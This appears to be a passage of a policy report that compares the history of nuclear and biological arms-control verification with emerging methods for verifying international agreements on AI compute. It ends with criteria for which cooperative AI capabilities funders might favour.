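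The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which made compliance easier to check than it would have been under a limit. As Baker notes, a state that wanted to maintain or improve the banned missiles would have had to test them at banned ranges, where its rival could track them. The engineers' early work on factory gates also helped negotiators. But the larger changes between 1983 and 1987 were political. The United States deployed new missiles in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out in protest, and Gorbachev later accepted both the elimination of the missiles and inspectors on Soviet soil. The governments signed the treaty without waiting for the X-ray machine that inspectors at Votkinsk needed to do their job well. The treaty entered into force in June 1988, nearly two years before the machine was ready.

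START I built on this experience, and Baker finds that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Technology may therefore help agreements gradually, by giving officials practice with inspections that turn out to be tolerable. But START I also allowed each side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, because neither would risk its missiles for monitoring. Verification was probably necessary for both the INF Treaty and START I, and improved Soviet-American relations decided the timing.

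The two countries did not always insist on verification. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own, although START I inspections covered much of the same ground until 2009. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance after that, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because maintaining a larger arsenal would cost too much. In the inspection game, this means the gain from cheating, G, was small, so a low p was enough.

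### A ban without verification

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before SALT I. The convention has no inspectors or monitoring network. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The same American government that thought a comprehensive test ban too hard to verify accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons. This was not necessarily a double standard, because a government can reasonably set a lower s when it expects less harm from cheating. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by signing, and secret Soviet work on germs seemed less threatening than secret Soviet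 progress on warheads.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Soon after signing it, the government set up a network of laboratories and factories under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its leading scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the violation in 1992.

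The inspection game predicts this result, because the chance of getting caught and the likely penalty were both low. The convention is evidence that states don't need verification to sign a treaty but do need it to trust one. It is less clear whether better tools would have helped. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment, so inspectors would need wide access. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

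### Why a comprehensive test ban took until 1996

Within a few years, seismology roughly met the standard the United States had set in 1963. If verification had been the only obstacle, a comprehensive ban should have followed around 1970. Instead, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, about one a week.

Very small tests were still hard to identify, but that cannot explain the whole delay. No government revived the magnitude 4.75 limit that both superpowers had accepted in 1960, even after monitoring it had become practical. Nixon and Brezhnev chose a cap of 150 kilotons in the TTBT of 1974. The Office of Technology Assessment later concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. A much lower cap would have been no harder to check, but it would have interfered with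 weapons development. Richards and Zavales quote Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems".

American standards also rose, from magnitude 4.75 in 1960 to something closer to 4 in 1963. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper written at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the mid-1980s, went much further. It called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. That is true, but the same objection applies to almost every arms agreement. Requiring s to be 1 means that no amount of research could have made a test ban acceptable, even though a much lower chance of detection is often enough to deter cheating.

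Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, make the strongest charge of deliberate delay. From 1982 to 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify the TTBT and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, although both countries had been observing the treaties for years. Van Der Vink and Paine credit the talks with producing new procedures and changing American views of Soviet compliance. But they argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw of seismology. In their view, the main obstacle was that several administrations avoided the question of whether to stop developing warheads that needed testing.

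The dispute over Soviet yields supports the charge of delay for much of the 1980s, since the Reagan administration kept accusing Moscow of violations after seismologists had explained why the yield estimates were too high. But the doubts were not simply invented, and the United States ratified the TTBT within about two years of the joint experiment that resolved them. Better measurements helped end the delay, and Gorbachev's willingness to let Americans measure Soviet tests on site probably helped as much.

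Someone can demand near-certain verification in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the American debate. Supporters of the treaty hold that any test small enough to escape detection would be too small to affect the strategic balance. Opponents think that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage, and some also argue that the country needs to test new weapons of its own. More sensitive seismometers help detect smaller tests, but they cannot resolve the disagreement over how much a very small test matters or whether the country needs new warheads.

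Richards and Zavales trace this confusion back to 1958, when Hans Bethe's panel judged both what a network could detect and the political risks of a test ban, although it had no diplomats or political scientists. At the Geneva conference that summer, the only State Department representatives were three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Physicists could estimate p, but governments were in effect also asking them to choose s.

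Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* (which shares its title with Van Der Vink and Paine's article) offers a more general explanation. It follows the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the usual American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement. A treaty needs a coalition within each state as well as a bargain between states, and coalitions are slow to build. This explanation doesn't assume that opponents are insincere. For example, if a third of the Senate will not vote for a treaty with fewer than eight inspections a year, and Moscow will not accept more than three, the treaty fails even if almost everyone involved would like to stop testing.

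The delay ended when politics changed. The Soviet Union announced a pause in testing in 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States in 1992. Formal negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994. In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. According to *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a joint statement by nongovernmental groups, they did so on the basis of a commitment to finish a test ban by 1996.

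This deadline mattered more than any new instrument. The Geneva talks ended in August 1996 without the unanimity the conference's rules required, because India objected. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The CTBTO built most of its sensor network only afterwards.

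Corden lists four main concerns that senators raised when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999: whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing, whether anyone could verify the treaty effectively, what undetected cheating might lead to, and whether the treaty was good for American security. Perfect monitoring would have resolved only the concerns about verification and cheating. Nobody can say how many of the 51 senators who voted against the treaty would then have changed their minds, but supporters were 18 votes short of the two-thirds they needed.

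Doubts about seismology were a real obstacle to a comprehensive test ban until 1963, and politics decided the timing after that. From the 1970s on, demands for better verification also served people who wanted to continue testing for other reasons.

### How often monitoring caught violations

Better tools might also help by catching cheating once a treaty exists. Baker reviewed the record of nuclear agreements and found no known major failures in the strongest widely used system of each kind. These systems are the inspections and data exchanges of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the sensor network that detects nuclear tests, and the strictest form of inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

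This is encouraging but weak evidence, because few states are known to have tried to cheat under these systems. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Baker finds only one allegation of a secret, serious violation. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and later left the INF Treaty. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States must have relied mainly on its own intelligence. The other notable case is Iran, where IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that the government had not declared. Other attempts could have succeeded without anyone knowing. Even if there were only these two attempts, a system with a 22 percent chance of catching each one would still have caught both about one time in 20.

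Weaker systems have clearly failed. Under the agreements that the IAEA introduced in the 1970s, inspectors mostly checked the facilities that a state declared. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections didn't reveal. Part of Iraq's program ran in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting, and it became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

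Governments then strengthened the system quickly. The IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as sampling for traces of nuclear material, and dozens of states agreed to broader inspections. Having the tools had not been enough to persuade governments to use them, but a shocking failure was. Even the earlier, weaker system may have deterred some cheating. Baker counts seven states without nuclear weapons that pursued them while belonging to the NPT, and none acquired them while still a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

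Political pressure can also add checks that inspectors do not need. The chief American negotiator of New START wrote that the treaty's other checks had made sharing missile test data unnecessary. She included the data sharing because some senators were determined to keep it.

### Where the agreements stand in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. Before the treaty expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its main limits. President Trump turned him down, according to an editorial in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control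 that included China.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. By August, the two governments were not holding any talks on the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But the leaders set no timetable, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted.

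New START did not end for lack of verification technology. Both countries still have monitoring satellites and know how to carry out the inspections, which they did for about nine years. Only a broader treaty that covered warheads in storage would need new tools.

The CTBT is nearly the opposite case, because its monitoring system works but the treaty is not in force. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it and, by the count in Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 had ratified it. Nine of the states whose ratification it requires have still not ratified. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the sensor network already works better than the negotiators expected. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council stated that a test explosion would defeat the treaty's "object or purpose".

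Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since the test ban treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it. This is consistent with the idea that a treaty can restrain states before it enters into force. However, the major powers had their own reasons to stop testing, and their restraint is now in doubt. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

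Governments could check each other's test sites before the treaty enters into force. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at those sites to show that they are not conducting small nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association and other groups recommended this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year, on the sidelines of other meetings, to discuss the alleged test at Lop Nur.

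## What verification tools are being developed for agreements on AI?

Engineers are building tools that would let states check each other's AI development, but most need years of further work. If the United States and China signed an agreement today, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and satellites. Researchers have started this work although governments have not yet opened talks on any such treaty, and some name Vela Uniform as their model. Their task is harder than the seismologists' in one respect, because computing power keeps growing. A state that cheats late in an agreement can advance faster than one that cheats at the start, so the tools have to keep improving to stay adequate.

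### What an agreement would have to check

Companies create an advanced AI model through a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model for weeks or months. Chips then run the finished model for users, a process called inference. Verification proposals focus on chips because chips are physical objects that few factories can make, while data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

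The proposed rules range from mild to strict. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let monitors follow it. This would give each side warning of the other's training runs without capping them. A stricter draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. A rule could also require developers to test whether a powerful model would help people build weapons of mass destruction, and to address any serious risk before releasing it widely.

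That last example comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who study rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They find that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, and they divide it into four questions:

- Did the state train its declared models in the way it says?
- Do those models have the properties that the rules require, such as acceptable test results?
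- Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centers did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places?

The nuclear inspectors in Iraq failed on the equivalent of the last question.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. The method also requires monitoring the supply chain, because inspectors would miss any chips that smugglers diverted on the way from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cheat would probably use several small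 ones.

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A cheat who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine answer from the declared location, so chips would first need better protection against tampering.

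### Finding out what the chips did

Verifiers can count a state's chips to learn how much computing it could do, and audit the chips' time to learn what it actually did. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verifiers confirm the operator's records for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million, but an operator who diverted the same amount every month would have enough after seven months.

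Power meters can help establish how much computing is done in total, because busy chips draw more electricity. They are unreliable for identifying the kind of computing, since a state could make a forbidden run's power use look like an ordinary run's.

Verifiers would therefore also check the records by repeating part of the computation. During a training run, the operator saves snapshots of the model, together with the code and data used between them. The verifier picks random stretches between snapshots, repeats the recorded steps from the first snapshot and checks that they lead to the next. If false records cover a tenth of the run and the verifier repeats 20 stretches, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. However, an operator might design data and code that pass this check while hiding something else. Repeating the work also requires the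 operator's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

Network taps, which copy the data that chips send each other, would give verifiers a record that the operator did not write. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which both sides would have to trust only simple analog parts that they can inspect, and repeated recomputation would catch faults in everything digital. Sandia gave similar advice about missile inspections.

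Verifiers could also limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve a finished model, because text for users needs little bandwidth. Chips that train a model together have to exchange very large updates, so the slow connection would keep a group from contributing efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

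Checks built into the hardware could reveal more about what chips did while exposing less of the model. Some chips already have a protected mode that runs only approved software and keeps the data secret from whoever operates the machine. With a stronger version, two states could agree on a test, run it on a secret model and see only the result, much as an information barrier shows inspectors only whether a warhead passes. A separate secure processor could also sit beside each chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Both would be inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that devices that can switch chips off could concentrate power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any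 shutdown.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show mathematically that a training run followed the rules, might eventually replace some of the hardware. Recent studies judged such proofs impractical for the largest models, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang disagree. They accept that no technical method for verifying training exists yet and that current rules based on the size of a run rely on developers' own reports.

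### What works now

| Method | What it can show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Where declared chips are | Access to data centers |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that resist tampering |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Better estimates of how much power honest work uses |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared run took place as described | A data center both sides trust, and tests for false records |
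| Network taps | Whether chips did only the declared work | Suitable taps and ways to analyze their data |
| Connection limits | That chips cannot usefully join a large run | Small hardware changes and inspections |
| Security features in chips | What a chip ran | Thoroughly vetted designs, and perhaps new chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Violations of any rule | Little preparation, but the results are uncertain |

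Baker made the first detailed comparison with nuclear verification in 2023 and was cautiously optimistic. States may hesitate to reveal where their data centers are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker roughly calculated that inspecting large data centers would cost at most slightly more than the inspections that states already accept for nuclear material. These comparisons hold only if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their contents, and if governments set up a limited system that they can expand later.

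Two years later Baker and colleagues examined the engineering in detail and described six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance soon. The amount depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and nobody can measure either in advance.

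Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could already verify many AI agreements, mostly those to share knowledge or pool resources. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a jointly checked data center that can analyze secret data without revealing it. The estimate is fairly robust because it assumes that states can train models across scattered sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use the same technology. The outlook for verifying rules on AI weapons remains poor even after five years.

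Scher and Thiergart also conclude that most methods need years of research, but stress that access can replace technology. A government that let inspectors watch its data centers closely could offer strong evidence of compliance now. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because nobody could show that a working one was complying. Better tools would let states switch them back on, so states would give up much less by signing.

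### How growing computing power erodes an agreement

If two states freeze their AI capabilities and one cheats, the other has to notice and respond before the cheater gets too far ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time it has. In the model, a follower starts six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still, because it learns a lot by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. The model assumes that both sides keep adding chips during the freeze, doubling their computing power every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

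In Gan's example a state that complies gets 2.5, a cheat that nobody catches in time gets 3.2, and a cheat that the other side catches in time gets 1.0, because both then race openly. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5. The condition from the basic inspection game gives a threshold of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough. If monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposure within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to 32 percent gives m = 0.383/w. As the time available shrinks, the state has to buy more monitoring:

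| Months since the freeze began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each state than an open race, and the cost of monitoring exceeds that gain after 18.9 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A well-known proposal from the AI Futures Project calls for a five-year pause.

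The dates are only illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs without evidence about what governments want. The model also treats the follower passing the frozen leader as decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first. However, the model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and not the secrets it may expose, so real agreements might stop being worthwhile sooner. The general result is more convincing than the dates. Less burdensome verification lengthens an agreement, and a standard that is adequate in the first year may be useless in the third. Seismologists had an easier task in this respect, because an explosion of a given size did not become harder to detect over time.

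States would also need to be able to withdraw quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, since the fastest builders have completed a large data center in about that time.

### Who pays for the work and who wants it

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo would benefit from such support, and cites Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as inspiration. It reports that another firm, Lucid Computing, has put verification equipment on racks of chips in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. *The People Building a Way to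 Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people behind such technology as a small group of engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Much of the publicly known funding comes from philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, whereas Vela Uniform was soon spending about $66 million a year, when a dollar bought more than ten times as much. Longview is only one funder, but there is no public sign that governments are spending on Vela's scale. Baker and colleagues suggest that more could come from AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the agency that ran Vela.

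Governments have shown more interest in talking about AI safety than in accepting inspections. China announced official talks on AI as a result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. The United States had made no matching announcement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In July, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calling the approach modest and pragmatic. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use a September meeting to gain time for research on controlling AI, and called for a joint statement from the presidents afterwards.

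The United Nations (2025) has listed ways to verify what AI developers do, including audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for joint work on mechanisms that the US and China could both trust. It adds that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials.

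Some of the same tools could serve an agreement among companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, find that simple company records would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. At a company with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide work on 6,000 chips, and a few months of that work would count as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition.

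### The case that AI is the wrong kind of technology

Vaynman and Volpe give a general reason for doubt. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easily others can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and the economy use it. The transparency-security trade-off is worse when military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is widely used.

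| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, later space weapons: almost no agreements |

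Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell a dead zone and expect AI to fall into it. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and states will not show each other code that their companies and armed forces both depend on. They suggest that states instead agree on how they use AI, since the effects of an action are easier to observe than possession of a technology. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

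Rules that cover every training run above a certain size avoid half of this problem, because inspectors only need to tell large runs from small ones, whatever their purpose. The problem of secrets remains, because the same data center may serve customers, scientists and intelligence analysts. Harack and colleagues similarly think data-center rules could become verifiable but are pessimistic about weapons. How hard a technology is to verify can also change over time. Satellites had few uses when the superpowers first agreed on limits in space, but by the time the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, satellites had become so useful and so hard to tell apart that the talks failed. Inspections of AI may likewise become harder to accept as armies and companies depend more on it.

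Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, object to counting weapons and capping their number as a model for AI agreements. They say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section with this argument. They argue that one model can do legal work and help with a cyberattack on the same day without changing anything an inspector could count. In their view, nobody can inspect or cap computing time, finished models or engineering talent, and China would sign an agreement only to slow its rivals while it cheated. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

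They are right that nobody can count what a model might be used for. But their policy also depends on knowing where chips go, and they describe chips reaching Chinese users through smuggling and cloud services abroad. Such leaks would undermine export controls as well as a treaty, and a treaty would at least let inspectors into the data centers. Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective to stop it, so better sensors would not have helped.

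Daley accepts that monitoring large training runs is feasible for now but worries about how the parts of a monitoring system affect each other. If a state limits the data it hands over because it fears spying, its rival has more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. These collect more data, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can keep the reports until it has AI systems that extract more from them. Daley therefore thinks that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

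The obvious reply is privacy-preserving computation, which, as Lawfare explains, lets one side run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without showing the data. That would weaken the first link in Daley's chain, but nobody has shown that it works for a large data center when the opponent is a state. Daley wants each monitoring channel to let the inspected state verify exactly what the other side collected and kept.

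Even a rule whose compliance inspectors can check perfectly may stop restraining what states care about. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and some models improve when they spend longer on each answer, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats the size of a training run as a temporary warning sign that the parties would have to revise.

Daley proposes that agencies, laboratories and chip makers test the tools jointly before governments settle their positions, so that opponents can't invent new technical objections whenever a deal comes close. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban, working for two decades on methods that the CTBT later adopted. Daley thinks two decades would be too long for AI and suggests short cycles of testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises.

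## What do these cases suggest about choosing which cooperative AI capabilities to advance?

These cases suggest favoring tools that remove a specific obstacle to agreement, reveal little beyond whether a party is complying, and still work when critics try to defeat them. By that standard, tamper-proof records and contracts that bind all parties look like good choices for AI research, and better models of other agents' weaknesses look like a bad one. It is less clear whether funders can advance the good choices without also advancing the bad ones.

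In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues asked which capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation that benefits everyone involved, as opposed to coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. They offered several candidates, as guesses and not as findings:

- Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing and binds nobody. An agent that loses by listening can ignore it, so it should be hard to use against anyone.
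- Trusted mediators are third parties that pass on information or make decisions for both sides.
- Reputation systems, such as the ratings on shopping sites, give agents a reason to behave well with partners they may never meet again.
- Trusted hardware can verify observations, for example by making recordings from a self-driving car that nobody can alter after an accident.
- Multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, take effect only if every party consents. One party can make a unilateral commitment alone, and it may be a threat.

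They also described how success could do harm. Agents that cooperate well may do so at the expense of outsiders. Criminals trade more easily on the dark web because reputation systems help them judge whom to trust, and sellers can collude to keep prices high. Cooperative skills also help with coercion, because an agent that understands what another wants may also understand what it fears, and a device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too. Researchers can't just remove the coercive part, since cooperation often depends on punishment, as when the parties to a contract accept a penalty for breaking it.

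Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument holds only if both sides improve at about the same pace. For example, a company that gets a better model of its rivals a year before they do can profit from it in the meantime.

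The ability to make enforceable commitments can also be dangerous for the side that has it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, warns that this ability might help adversaries coerce the United States. Adversaries have little reason to demand a promise that nobody can enforce. The paper suggests focusing on commitments that meet reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

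### How funders have taken up the question

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 online seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should improve skills that reliably raise social welfare and avoid dangerously dual-use ones. They said the skills that can do harm include understanding other agents and making commitments. The foundation adopted their recommendation as a funding principle, and it also considers whether someone would do the work anyway.

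The Cooperative AI Foundation treats it as an open question whether differential progress is possible at all. Its grant guidance, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, invites research on that question and separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). *Research Grants 2025* gave both subjects top priority. One listed grant (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) went to Sophia Hatz, who also reviewed the nuclear analogies in AI research. She is working on ways to measure coercive capabilities in AI. Some of these capabilities also make commitments more credible.

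The foundation then announced a joint fund in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers AI agents that act for different owners. Reviewers consider whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £49.8 million on a program that, according to its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), funds tools that let agents deal with each other securely when they have no reason to trust one another. This is one of the closest modern parallels to Vela Uniform, since a government is deliberately funding technology that makes cooperation easier. But ARIA has no particular agreement in view, while Vela Uniform served a treaty that diplomats were already negotiating.

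### Six tests

Several authors have used the history of arms control to think about AI. Amodo, which cites Project Vela as a model, wants many teams to build systems to verify specific claims, so that governments have more than one plan to choose from. *What sixty years of arms control inspection data reveals* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) presents work from a two-day event where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students studied inspection records. Baker recommends preparing verification methods before governments want them. These authors mainly discuss rules for AI development. Extending the history to cooperative capabilities in general is an inference, and so are these six tests.

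1. **Does the tool remove a named obstacle to a particular agreement?** Vela Uniform had one, because nobody could reliably detect and identify small underground explosions. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* credits the defense agencies that ran the program with the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations. Information barriers, by contrast, solve a problem that no treaty has yet had to face. The obstacle also has to be technical. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that in 1963 neither Moscow's offer of three inspections nor Washington's request for seven came from a seismologist. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.
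2. **Does it reveal compliance and little else?** Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory for 13 years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Moscow could tolerate them partly because their equipment showed little beyond whether a banned missile was leaving.
3. **Can rivals share it and trust its readings?** American satellite photographs were excellent, but officials could not show them to anyone who doubted an accusation. Seismologists built up shared knowledge much earlier than governments built a shared network. Console, in *The GSE Story*, notes that experts from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, published a joint study of seismic monitoring in 1969.
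4. **Have critics tried their hardest to beat it?** Nobody had done this for the Geneva network of 1958, and the theory of cavity decoupling cast doubt on it within months.
5. **Can it be ready before the political opening?** Engineers began studying missile factory gates in 1983, and the treaty that needed them came in 1987. The negotiators who wrote the comprehensive test ban in the 1990s drew on nearly four decades of research, according to Corden.
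6. **Is it worth having if no agreement comes?** The worldwide seismograph network helped to establish plate tectonics while governments went on testing underground. Funders can't predict politics, so a tool with other uses is a safer bet.

The Corona spy satellites would have done badly on several of these tests, yet they led to the satellites that verified SALT I. The tests would therefore predict poorly which technologies end up helping. They may still be a reasonable guide for spending money meant for cooperation, since the CIA and the Air Force were going to pay for Corona anyway.

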